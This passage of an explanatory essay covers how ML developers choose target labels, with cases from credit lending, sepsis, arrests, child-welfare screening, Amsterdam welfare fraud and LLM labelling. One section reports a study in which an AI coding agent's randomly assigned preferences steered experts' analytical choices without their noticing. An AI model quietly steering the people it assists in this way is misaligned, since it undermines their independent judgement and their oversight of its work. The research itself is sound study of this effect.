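Many people fell in the 476–525 band, which straddles the cut-off, and the models sorted them only slightly better than chance. Free tax statistics by postal area did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold data that might have helped, but the data scientist could not tell without buying it, and the company decided not to buy it. Two months later, the company halted the project.

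Each step made sense given the one before, yet the last label would have treated some people very differently from the first. Suppose a woman has a credit score of 480, and one dealer has approved 30% of similar applicants. A matching model could send her details to that dealer, but with the cut-off at 500, no dealer would receive them.

Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was the fairer option. A model trained on dealers' decisions would also learn their prejudices. If dealers had been turning away people from a certain district, a matching model would stop sending them people from that district, whereas the cut-off would still pass on anyone who lived there and had a score of 520. The better label depends on whether the priority is to widen access to loans or to counteract dealers' bias. The staff did not explicitly debate these consequences. They chose a label based on the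 data they had, the price of more data and the difficulty of the prediction task.

The substitute label also changed how people understood the goal. A business analyst later blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, since people have bad credit for thousands of reasons that no database captures. That explains why the team could not predict scores near 500, but not why the company could not predict which dealers would approve which people, since it never had the data to build that model.

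This is one unfinished project at one company, observed by a researcher who also worked there, although Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several of the company's other projects.

Sometimes an organisation has plenty of data, but its goal is the problem. Passi and Barocas cite US universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university that could give one needy student a full $20,000 scholarship can instead offer $5,000 each to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so the university collects $240,000 over four years. An applicant's response to price is a good label for raising revenue. A university that wanted the most diverse intake with an acceptable graduation rate would need a different label, such as graduation. Managers make the decisive choice here when they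 set the aim, and better measurement by the data scientists would only serve that aim more efficiently.

### Five criteria for a workable label

CarCorp's staff judged each label by several standards at once, as did the 15 data scientists interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage*, eight in education and seven in healthcare. The data scientists described how they had chosen labels in past projects and worked through a hypothetical project. They tried to satisfy five criteria: a label should capture the construct (validity), be easy to define (simplicity), be possible to forecast from the features they had (predictability), carry over to other settings (portability) and not take too much time or money (resource requirements).

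These criteria help explain why medical cost became such a common label for need. It is simple, portable and inexpensive. Its weakness is validity, which is also the hardest criterion for a team to check against its own data.

When a label failed on one criterion, the data scientists often *swapped* it for another, as CarCorp did when dealer decisions proved too scarce. Others *composed* several outcomes into one label to cover more of what they cared about, as in the label combining health and cost that Optum tested with Obermeyer and colleagues. Composing a label also requires deciding how much each part should count. Suppose a clinic adds up emergency visits and missed appointments. If each counts as 1, a patient with three missed appointments ranks above a patient with two emergency visits, by 3 to 2. If an emergency visit counts as 3 instead, the second patient leads by 6 to 3.

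A team can also keep the outcome but redefine it until the data can support a prediction. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) gives an example from earlier research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians would like a warning 12 hours before sepsis begins, but patients' records contain few signs of it that early. If developers change the label to sepsis within 6 or 3 hours, the model has more evidence, but doctors have less time to act.

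A shorter warning time can be worth accepting if it lets a model identify more patients. Suppose that, of 100 patients who will develop sepsis, a 12-hour model identifies 30 and a 3-hour model identifies 80, with the same number of false alarms. If early treatment prevents serious harm in half of the patients identified 12 hours ahead and a quarter of those identified 3 hours ahead, the 12-hour model prevents 15 cases of harm and the 3-hour model prevents 20. The 12-hour label would be better only if treatment 12 hours ahead were more than about 2.7 times (80 divided by 30) as effective as treatment 3 hours ahead.

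Predictability is a legitimate criterion for choosing a label, because nobody can use a forecast that is little better than chance. The 3-hour label still refers to sepsis, and doctors can weigh the lost hours against the extra patients identified. CarCorp, by contrast, switched from predicting a dealer's decision to predicting a number that only partly determines it, and it had too few dealer decisions to measure how much it lost by switching.

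*Measurement as Bricolage* partially defends this improvisation. The title borrows Claude Lévi-Strauss's anthropological term for making do with the materials at hand. Social scientists are taught to define a construct, design a test of it and then collect data, but data scientists mostly receive data that others collected for another purpose. The interviewees often acknowledged that their labels were imperfect. Some found good solutions that they probably would not have planned in advance, and some gave up on a project when no available label was good enough. On this view, measurement theory will have little influence on practice unless it allows for teams that cannot collect their own data.

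This argument is a good guide to what to ask of data scientists, but it doesn't settle what to accept from the organisations that employ them. A tight budget may explain why a hospital ranks patients by a poor label, but the patients it overlooks are no less ill. An organisation can also pay for better data or decide not to build the system. The interviews cannot show how often other criteria take priority over validity, because they rely on 15 people's memories of their own work.

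### Clinical tools designed around the available data

Published research offers a way to check the choice without relying on memory. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) searched two medical and scientific databases for papers from January 2023 to June 2024 that presented decision-support tools trained on the free text of patients' health records. They found 72 entries and kept 10 papers after removing duplicates and unsuitable studies.

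For each paper, the researchers recorded the clinical problem given in the introduction to justify the tool. From this they derived an ideal label, specifying what the model should predict and who should supply the answers, such as a specialist, a general practitioner or a laboratory. They then compared this ideal with the label the developers had used. Where the two clearly differed, they read the paper sentence by sentence to see how the developers had justified going ahead with their label.

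In the mismatched designs, developers chose the label based on the datasets they could get. They knew the resulting tool could not achieve the main clinical goal, but they justified continuing by pointing to other goals. Vague descriptions of what the model did then made the limitation harder to see.

All three findings can apply to the same project. Suppose a team wants to warn nurses about patients who are likely to fall. The only dataset it can get leaves out falls that didn't lead to a scan, so the model doesn't learn to predict them. The team carries on because the project also demonstrates a new way of analysing nurses' notes. Its paper then describes the model as one that "predicts falls", and a hospital that reads the summary has no reason to ask about scans.

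Ten papers from one area of medical research cannot show how common the problem is. Kernahan and colleagues also lacked full access to the underlying datasets and sometimes had to infer the ideal label themselves, so a developer could dispute their reading of the goal. However, their method is more likely to undercount poor labels than to overcount them, because it catches only those that can be identified from a paper's text. They therefore do not call any of the remaining designs valid.

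### An experiment on choosing labels

Interviews and published papers cannot separate the appeal of an easily predicted label from the other pressures on a team. Guo and colleagues tried to isolate that appeal in a controlled experiment with 48 participants.

They begin by splitting the problem in two. Call the construct Y\*, for instance whether a person has long COVID. No column in the dataset contains Y\*. It does contain recorded outcomes U, such as diagnosis codes and survey answers, and someone has to choose a rule g that turns them into a label:

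Y = g(U)

A model f then predicts that label from the features X. Developers can test f by comparing its predictions with the recorded values of Y, but they cannot test g in the same way because they have no values of Y\* to compare with Y. Software can therefore measure a label's *performance*, meaning how well a model predicts it, but someone who knows the subject must judge the label's *relevance* to the construct.

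In the experiment, participants chose a label for a stated modelling goal, using software that quickly built and tested a model for any label they wanted to try. The researchers compared four versions of the interface. One recommended the most relevant labels first, a second recommended those with the best performance, and a third recommended labels on the "Pareto front", explained below. The fourth made no recommendations and let participants explore freely.

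The table uses invented scores to show how the recommendations can differ for the same set of labels.

| Possible label for long COVID | Relevance (0–10) | Performance (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient reports symptoms three months after infection | 9 | 62 |
| Doctor records a diagnosis of long COVID | 7 | 74 |
| Patient sees a specialist after infection | 5 | 70 |
| Patient has any further appointment | 2 | 90 |

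Reported symptoms rank highest for relevance, and further appointments rank highest for predictive performance, even though almost anyone might have one. A label is on the Pareto front if no other label is better on one quality and at least as good on the other. The specialist visit is not on the front, because the doctor's diagnosis scores higher on both. The other three labels are on the front, so the participant has to decide how much relevance to give up for better predictions.

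Quick feedback helped participants explore more efficiently. But those who saw no relevance information tended to choose labels that were easier to predict and less relevant to the goal, whether the software recommended labels by performance or made no recommendations. Guo and colleagues call this tendency *performance bias*. Participants who saw relevance estimates, alone or combined with performance, chose labels that fitted the goal better.

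It is not very surprising that people choose more relevant labels when a screen shows them which ones are relevant. The free-exploration group is more informative because nobody steered its members towards performance. They could see a score for performance but none for relevance, as is usual with standard modelling software.

The scenarios only simulated choosing a label, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real project. An experienced hospital worker might immediately notice that further appointments are a poor sign of long COVID, but deadlines and a client waiting for a working model could make a high performance score even more tempting. The remedy also depends on someone supplying the relevance estimates, which, by the researchers' own reasoning, no dataset can confirm. If the estimates are wrong, an interface that displays them will steer users towards the wrong label.

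### When an AI agent recommends the outcome

Many analysts now work with AI agents that write and run code and suggest how to set up the analysis. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested how far such suggestions determine the choice of outcome. The study came from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the agent used in the study.

The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of decisions. Each analysed data about an advisory programme for the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended extending or ending it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four analytical decisions they had to make: how to measure the outcome, how to compare farms, which farms to cover and how to weight them. For each decision the researchers had prepared two defensible options, and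 without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the evidence clearly supported the other option.

The outcome could be crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. Suppose a farm of 20 hectares grows 100 tonnes at a cost of $10,000, and after joining the programme it grows 105 tonnes at a cost of $10,800. Its yield per hectare rises by 5%, from 5 to 5.25 tonnes, but its yield per $1,000 of operating cost falls by about 3%, from 10 to 9.7 tonnes. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%, so an analyst who saw this pattern across all farms would recommend extending the programme if the outcome was yield per hectare and ending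 it if the outcome was yield per unit of cost.

Across the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) reports that the figure was 92% for the outcome measure alone. Across all four decisions, reversing the agent's preference changed the share of participants who chose a given option by 72 percentage points. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon it if the agent disagreed than if it agreed.

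The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation, where its preference made a difference of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and deserves less weight than the main result. It suggests that an analyst can resist advice on the conclusion and still reach the one that the choice of measures produces.

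Afterwards, most participants accurately recalled what they had decided, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked for reasons, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. A written justification for a label may therefore be sincere and well argued without showing where the choice came from.

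The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, as KIberblick notes. This weakens the borderline results more than the 72-point effect, which is too large for a late change of plan to explain easily. The researchers designed both options to be defensible, so the experiment cannot show that following the agent led to worse decisions. It also does not show that participants would have resisted a persuasive colleague any better. Participants were estimating a programme's effect rather than training a model to rank people, although both tasks require someone to choose the outcome.

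Working with the agent had benefits too. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, reports that serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. A smaller study, however, was less favourable. Iqbal's *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, which left less of the test finished.

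Technical checks are also of limited use here. A reviewer can find a coding error by running the program again, but this won't settle whether to use yield per hectare or yield per cost, because both are calculated correctly. In ordinary use, nobody randomises the agent's preference across analysts, so many offices using the same model may all adopt the same measure and take their agreement as independent confirmation. The researchers suggest that an agent should present the best case for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before making a recommendation.

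### Why the choice disappears from view

A hospital that buys a risk score usually has no part in choosing the label. The developers of Impact Pro had chosen cost as the label before any doctor saw a patient's percentile. A hospital that consulted the Society of Actuaries' evaluation could pick the best predictor of cost without considering whether cost was the right thing to predict.

Datasets can reflect earlier choices in much the same way. The labels CarCorp could use depended on its suppliers' credit bands, whose cutoffs it did not choose. In medicine, a column called "deterioration" might record transfers to intensive care, which depend partly on whether a bed was free. A team that trains a model on this column adopts that definition, even though the column's name does not indicate it.

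Modelling software generally requires the user to specify a label first. Automated machine learning (AutoML) tools prepare the data, train and tune models and pick the best one, but the user must still define the prediction problem. *Measurement as Bricolage* identifies only two systems designed specifically to help people construct a label, compared with a great many that help them explore data, train models or test for unfairness. Software that compares labels can introduce its own bias. Guo and colleagues describe a system that tries every possible label in a dataset and shows the results to the user, who may then choose the label that the models predict best.

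Much of the documentation also starts late. A team can complete standard checklists and templates, which cover a dataset's contents and a model's intended uses and test results, without mentioning any label it rejected. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) identifies the choices of target, inputs and population to make predictions about as the three main decisions in framing a problem. It describes protocols for checking the validity of these decisions as future research. Legal duties to document a system, which a later section covers, help only if someone recorded the choice of label when it was made.

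Often nobody has a reason to revisit the choice of label. Passi and Barocas quote an earlier report, which Barocas co-wrote, on how teams make many of these decisions quickly, before they know whether the project will succeed, and rarely go back to them. If CarCorp's model had worked, its documentation would probably have reported how accurately it predicted scores above 500. A regulator who read that figure could have questioned the cut-off, but could not have known that the company had first wanted to predict dealers' decisions and had given up for lack of data.

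## Checking what the label records: arrests, removals, fraud findings and raters' judgements

The label that CarCorp first wanted was a dealer's decision, and many labels in public agencies are also decisions about people. Police make arrests, judges order children removed from their homes, and caseworkers mark benefit claims as suspicious. Each decision depends partly on what the person did and partly on how closely the institution was watching and how it responded. Before using such a label, developers need to know how often it misses true cases, how often it is applied wrongly, and whether either error is more common in some groups.

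### How recorded rates differ from true rates

Take a group of people, some of whom commit an offence within two years. Let *a* be the chance that the records show an offence for someone who committed one, and *b* the chance that they show one for someone who did not. The recorded rate is the sum of these two contributions:

recorded rate = a × true rate + b × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 residents, and 20% of the residents in each commit an offence. Police detect 50% of the offenders in North and 25% in South, and they never record an innocent person as an offender. The labels then show 100 offenders in North and 50 in South. A model calibrated on these labels gives residents an average score of 10% in North and 5% in South. It rates North residents as twice as risky on average, although both districts have the same rate of offending.

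Label errors can also make an accurate model look biased. Suppose another model flags all 200 offenders in each district and nobody else. An auditor who checks it against the labels will count 100 false alarms in North and 150 in South, and may conclude that the model is unfair to South.

Missed cases do less damage when the same share is missed everywhere. If police detected half of all offenders in both districts, every recorded rate would be half the true rate and the order of the two districts would not change. An office that ranks people and takes the top 150 could still use those rates, but a court that releases everyone whose predicted risk is below 10% would release people whose true risk was almost 20%.

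False records matter most when true cases are rare. Suppose 2% of people commit an offence, and police record 80% of them but also wrongly record 3% of everyone else. The recorded rate is then 1.6% + 2.9% = 4.5%, and almost two thirds of the people with the label are innocent.

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate, provided that *a* is greater than *b*:

true rate = (recorded rate − b) / (a − b)

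But developers cannot work out *a* or *b* from the records alone. A recorded rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 10% with perfect records, 20% if police miss half of all offenders, or 5% if they catch every offender and wrongly record about 5% of everyone else. Developers need outside information to tell which is right, such as a survey of victims or the IRS's random audits. Without it, they can test a range of plausible values for *a* and *b*, which a later section covers.

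### Arrest as a label for reoffending

COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that some US courts use, scores defendants from 1 to 10 by their risk of reoffending. According to Jacobs and Wallach, its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for White defendants. Critics replied that the scores were calibrated for both groups. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that much of the research that followed treated the recorded outcome as the truth. In these analyses, someone scored as high risk who reoffended without being caught counted as a false positive.

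Many offenders are not caught. Fogliato and colleagues cite a national survey showing that victims reported only about 40% of violent crimes to the police in 2019. If police made an arrest in half of the reported cases, about 20% of violent crimes would lead to an arrest (0.4 × 0.5).

However, the COMPAS label covers two years, and people who commit several crimes have several chances of being arrested. If each crime independently has a chance *q* of leading to an arrest, the chance of at least one arrest after *n* crimes is:

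1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* at 20%, the label detects 20% of people who commit one crime, 67% of those who commit five and 89% of those who commit ten. It is therefore a better label for frequent offending than for any offending, which may suit a court concerned mainly with frequent offenders. Differences in policing still affect it, so where *q* is 10%, the label detects only 41% of people who commit five crimes.

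#### Drug offences

Drug offences usually have no victim who calls the police, so police records of them depend largely on where officers look. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug use took place, made by applying national survey answers to a simulated population that matched the city's residents. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the police records were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods where most residents were poor and non-White.

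The researchers then ran a predictive policing algorithm on the police records. The algorithm would have sent officers mostly to the neighbourhoods where they had already made many arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

A model that ranks people by drug arrests would have the same problem as this algorithm, which ranked places. The survey and the police records are not fully comparable, because the survey measured drug use while the records also include dealing, which may be more concentrated. But dealing would have to be much more concentrated than use to explain the whole difference.

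#### Violent offences

Defenders of arrest data reply that the distortion is smaller for violent crime. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, and Recidivism*, used arrests for violent offences to test a federal risk tool for racial bias. Fogliato and colleagues summarise the evidence for this approach. The racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of people arrested. Several studies also found that police arrest Black violent offenders at lower rates than White ones, and officers have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a violent crime.

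To test the claim, Fogliato and colleagues analysed almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White. The table shows how often these incidents led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
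| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All of these offences | 56% | 42% |

These figures suggest that arrests understate violent offending by Black people relative to White people, which is the opposite of the usual worry. If a Black person and a White person are equally likely to commit a robbery that the police hear about, the White person is almost twice as likely to receive the label.

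Much of the gap came from where the offences took place. In Memphis, Tennessee, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Suppose two men, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, each have a 30% chance of committing one simple assault that the police hear about. The man in Nashville has a 16% chance of receiving the arrest label, and the man in Memphis has an 8% chance. A model trained on both cities' records would tend to underestimate the risk of people with characteristics common in Memphis.

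Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for lower arrest rates in places where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot separate these explanations. When the researchers tried to isolate the effect of race with a statistical model, even the direction of the estimated effect depended on the sample of crimes they used.

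Whether an offence leads to an arrest also depends on the type of offence. Only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest, so a tool that predicts any violent arrest will tend to underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders compared with people who commit aggravated assault.

The study covers only crimes the police knew about, and some agencies may have left out cases they did not solve. It also has no information on wrongful arrests, so it provides some evidence about *a* but none about *b*.

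Skeem and Lowenkamp's reply is sound as a comparison between types of crime. Arrest for a violent offence is a better label than arrest for any offence if the main worry is that heavier policing exaggerates the risk of Black defendants. It also measures danger to others more closely, which judges often need to know. But it is a poor way to compare people from cities with very different arrest rates.

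Tests for bias can have the same flaw as the label. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) found relatively modest racial bias in risk tools when it compared people with similar arrest records. But people with the same number of arrests may have committed different numbers of offences. The researchers therefore used surveys of drug use and of crime victims to estimate how many offences each group committed, dividing its arrests by the share of its offences that lead to arrest. For example, 500 arrests imply 1,000 offences if half of offences lead to arrest, and 2,000 if a quarter do. This does not identify who committed the unrecorded offences, so the researchers needed further assumptions to assign them to individuals. Most of these tools also use arrest records as inputs, a problem covered in a later section.

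### Removal from home as a label for danger to a child

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide. State law requires an investigation of any report of abuse or severe neglect, so the tool is used only for other reports. The construct is the child's risk of serious harm, and the label is whether a court orders the child's removal from home within two years of the report.

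Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) explains how the developers chose this label. Deaths and near-deaths are objective, but the developers found only 21 children in almost five years who had suffered one after an earlier report. They could not use confirmed maltreatment because it had no meaningful definition for this type of report. The remaining candidates were a new report, for children whose cases staff had not investigated, and removal, for children whose cases staff had investigated.

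The first version of the tool predicted both new reports and removals, and showed staff the higher of the two scores. The county stopped using new reports as a label in late 2018, and *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons. Parents in a custody dispute may call the hotline repeatedly about the same issue. Black children are also most overrepresented at the reporting stage, so a model that predicts reports tends to give them higher scores. Staff found that high scores on this label often did not match the cases they thought they should investigate, and a comparison with hospital records suggested that the label added nothing to the removal label.

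Removal has clear advantages over new reports as a label. Only a judge can order a removal, normally after hearing evidence, whereas a report can come from a neighbour. Removals are also common enough to train a model, since 13% of the children whose cases staff investigated were in foster care within two years.

But removal is still a decision of the child-protection system, and errors in it can differ between groups. Suppose 10% of children in each of two groups are in serious danger, and the system removes 60% of them. It also removes 2% of the other children in the first group and 6% in the second, perhaps because officials more often mistake poverty for neglect there. The recorded rates are:

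- First group: 0.6 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 7.8%
- Second group: 0.6 × 10% + 0.06 × 90% = 11.4%

A model calibrated on removals would rate the second group almost one and a half times as risky as the first, although the danger is the same in both. Nearly half of the removals in the second group would involve children who were not in serious danger.

The tool can also influence its own label. In *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Gerchick and colleagues ask how anyone can measure the tool's errors when it helps determine whether the predicted removal happens. A high score makes an investigation more likely, and if the investigation leads to a removal, the score will look correct in the records.

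Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports that investigators and later caseworkers never see the score, so it cannot directly influence their recommendation to the judge. But the score still influences which families investigators visit. Of the children whose reports staff investigated, 13% were in foster care within two years, compared with 5% of those whose reports they did not investigate. Part of this difference must reflect the staff's ability to spot dangerous cases, and we cannot tell from the records alone how much comes from the investigation itself. The next section covers this problem.

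The county also cites evidence that racial gaps have narrowed. In one study, the gap between investigation rates for Black and White children among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the county introduced the tool. This is a good reason to prefer the tool to unaided screening if the aim is to investigate children with similar scores at similar rates. It does not show that removal is an accurate label, because the scores that define "highest-risk" come from a model trained on removals.

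#### Checking the score against hospital records

The developers acknowledged that their model might be predicting how the system responds instead of the harm a child would suffer. To check, Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the scores to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of each type of hospital visit after a high-risk report with the odds after other reports. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

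| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury classed as abusive | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Children with high scores had more injuries. This is better evidence for the label than any accuracy figure based on removals, because the hospital's records come from outside the child-protection system. However, doctors also have to judge whether an injury was abusive.

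The cancer row is a placebo test. Neglect doesn't cause childhood cancer, so a score that measures danger at home should not predict it. Vaithianathan and colleagues saw no strong correlation and concluded that the tool identifies only the risk of abuse-related injuries. For all children, the cancer ratio could be due to chance. But for non-Black children it was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than the same group's ratio for abusive injury. For these children, the score may partly track something other than danger at home, such as how often a family uses the hospital.

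All three harm ratios were also lower for Black children. One possible reason is that removals of Black children more often reflect something other than danger, which would be label bias. Another is that Black and non-Black families use hospitals differently. Either explanation would fit the ratios, but in both cases a high score is a weaker predictor of later injuries for Black children than for other children.

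#### How the label drops out of the description

The county's 2024 paper says the tool estimates the chance of a court-ordered removal. Its public web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". This description replaces the label, removal, with the construct, harm. It could also mislead readers about the size of the risk because, as the ACLU notes, even among children with the highest score, fewer than half are removed.

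*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another US county, used a similar tool that also had removal as its label, on the grounds that removal implies a high risk of maltreatment. Workers there knew that the scores did not rise in proportion to the chance of removal, but in their meetings they seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20, not the probability behind it.

### "Worth investigating" as a label for benefit fraud

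Amsterdam's welfare office tested a model called Smart Check on live benefit applications in 2023. Previously, caseworkers read each application and passed those they thought worth investigating to colleagues, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworkers' decision about which applications to investigate, using 15 features such as assets and earlier benefit claims.

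In Amsterdam's experiment with welfare AI, the label was whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It came from 3,400 past investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw that the Pulitzer Center republished. Lighthouse Reports adds that the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

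This label is much broader than fraud. An investigation could end in a rejection, a smaller payment or a request to correct the paperwork. "Worth investigating" could therefore cover both someone who hid €20,000 in savings and someone who misunderstood a question about rent. A council that represents benefit recipients objected that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city included honest mistakes because it wanted to stop people from receiving money they would later have to repay, and a mistake can lead to debt just as fraud can. That makes the label reasonable for deciding who should get a phone call or help with a form, but harder to defend for deciding who should face an investigator with the power to visit their home.

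Another Dutch municipality chose a narrower label for people already receiving benefits. Its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *reexamining benefit recipients*, describes a model whose label was whether a past investigation had found a payment unlawful. This label records a conclusion about the payment, not whether the case had seemed worth pursuing. It still depends on investigators' judgement and exists only for people they investigated.

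#### Training cases that did not resemble applicants

More than half of Smart Check's training cases had the label, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit population. A model trained on such data will score ordinary applicants too high unless its developers correct for the difference.

Suppose half of the training cases are worth investigating, compared with 7% of applicants, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Smart Check flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. Correcting for the difference between the groups means multiplying these odds by 0.075, the ratio of the odds among applicants (7 to 93) to the odds in the training data (1 to 1). The corrected odds are about 0.096, a probability of roughly 9%. An official who read the score as a 56% chance would greatly overestimate the case for investigating.

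Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot's cut-off was probably too low, partly for this reason. A higher cut-off would have flagged fewer people, but it could not have corrected labels that staff had applied inconsistently.

#### What happened in the tests

In the first test, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one. The developers reweighted the training cases in response. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, they gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. They did the reverse among applicants without the label. This removed most of the gap on the test data.

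The city then ran almost 1,600 live applications through the model. Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them, and it was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city ended the project in November 2023, having spent about €500,000 on it by its own estimate, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

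Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain the reversal, which is harder to investigate because the label depends on city staff's decisions about which flags were wrong. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes how an enforcement employee checked whether each flagged application was worth investigating. If these employees were stricter with some groups than with others, the measured bias would reflect their standards as well as the model's errors. Changing the weights can make a model flag one group less often, but it cannot identify which of that group's labels were wrong.

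The problem also remained after the city ended the pilot and went back to decisions by caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. This would change the construct from error to unmet need and require new data, since the office has no application records for people who have never applied.

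### Labels from human raters

Developers also pay people to answer questions about photos, comments or documents. The wording of the question can change the label even if every rater answers carefully.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with rules such as a dress code and a housing policy that banned aggressive dogs. One group of raters answered only factual questions, such as whether the dog in a photo looked aggressive, without knowing about the rule. Another group read the rule and judged whether the photo showed a violation. A factual answer counted as a violation if it reported a feature the rule prohibited.

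Raters who knew the rule found fewer violations than raters who only checked for the prohibited feature, which suggests that applying a rule involves more than checking for that feature. The difference ranged from 8% for the dress code to 20% for the dogs. Models trained on the factual labels also predicted violations more often where people who judged the rule directly saw none.

Suppose a landlord uses such a model to screen photos of 1,000 tenants' dogs. If raters who judge whether each dog breaks the rule would reject 200, and the factual labels imply rejecting 400, a model that reproduces the factual labels will reject 200 more dogs than those raters would.

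Developers can reuse factual labels when a rule changes, and raters do not need to learn the rule. The stricter labels may also be right. A landlord may really want to ban every dog that looks aggressive, and raters who know the rule may be making exceptions that its author would reject. But when a model replaces someone who used to apply the rule, that person's judgement is the natural thing to reproduce, so raters should answer the question that person would have answered.

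### Labels from language models

Developers can now ask a language model to label thousands of documents at a fraction of the cost of human raters. Chehbouni and colleagues, who review research on this and other uses of language models as judges, argue that its adoption has outpaced the evidence for its validity. Researchers have mostly defended the practice by showing that a model's ratings correlate with people's ratings. This tests convergent validity, but a high correlation supports the model's ratings only to the extent that the human ratings are themselves valid.

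Those ratings are often poorly defined. Chehbouni and colleagues cite SummEval, a widely used set of text summaries with human ratings for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored the grammar and writing of individual sentences from 1 to 5. Later studies used the same human scores to validate language models but gave the models different tasks. One study used a scale from 1 to 3 and added spelling and word choice to the definition. Another asked which of two summaries was more fluent without defining fluency. A high correlation between the model's scores and the human scores therefore does not show that both measured the same quality.

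The review also describes research in which language models followed their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, or confused fluency with relevance. Much of this evidence comes from older models, and newer ones may follow instructions better, but a more capable model cannot resolve a disagreement about what the label should mean. The review cites evidence that correlations can be artificially high when human raters are unsure.

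Errors can also build up when a language model copies human labels. Suppose a child-welfare agency wants to label old case notes by whether they describe neglect, and 5% of them do. Human reviewers correctly label 80% of the notes that describe neglect and wrongly label 10% of the others as neglect. The agency then trains a language model that agrees with the reviewers 90% of the time, both when they find neglect and when they do not.

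For a true case, the chance that the model applies the label is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. For any other case, it is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. The table shows the result for 10,000 case notes.

| Who applies the label | Notes labelled as neglect | Of these, true cases | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
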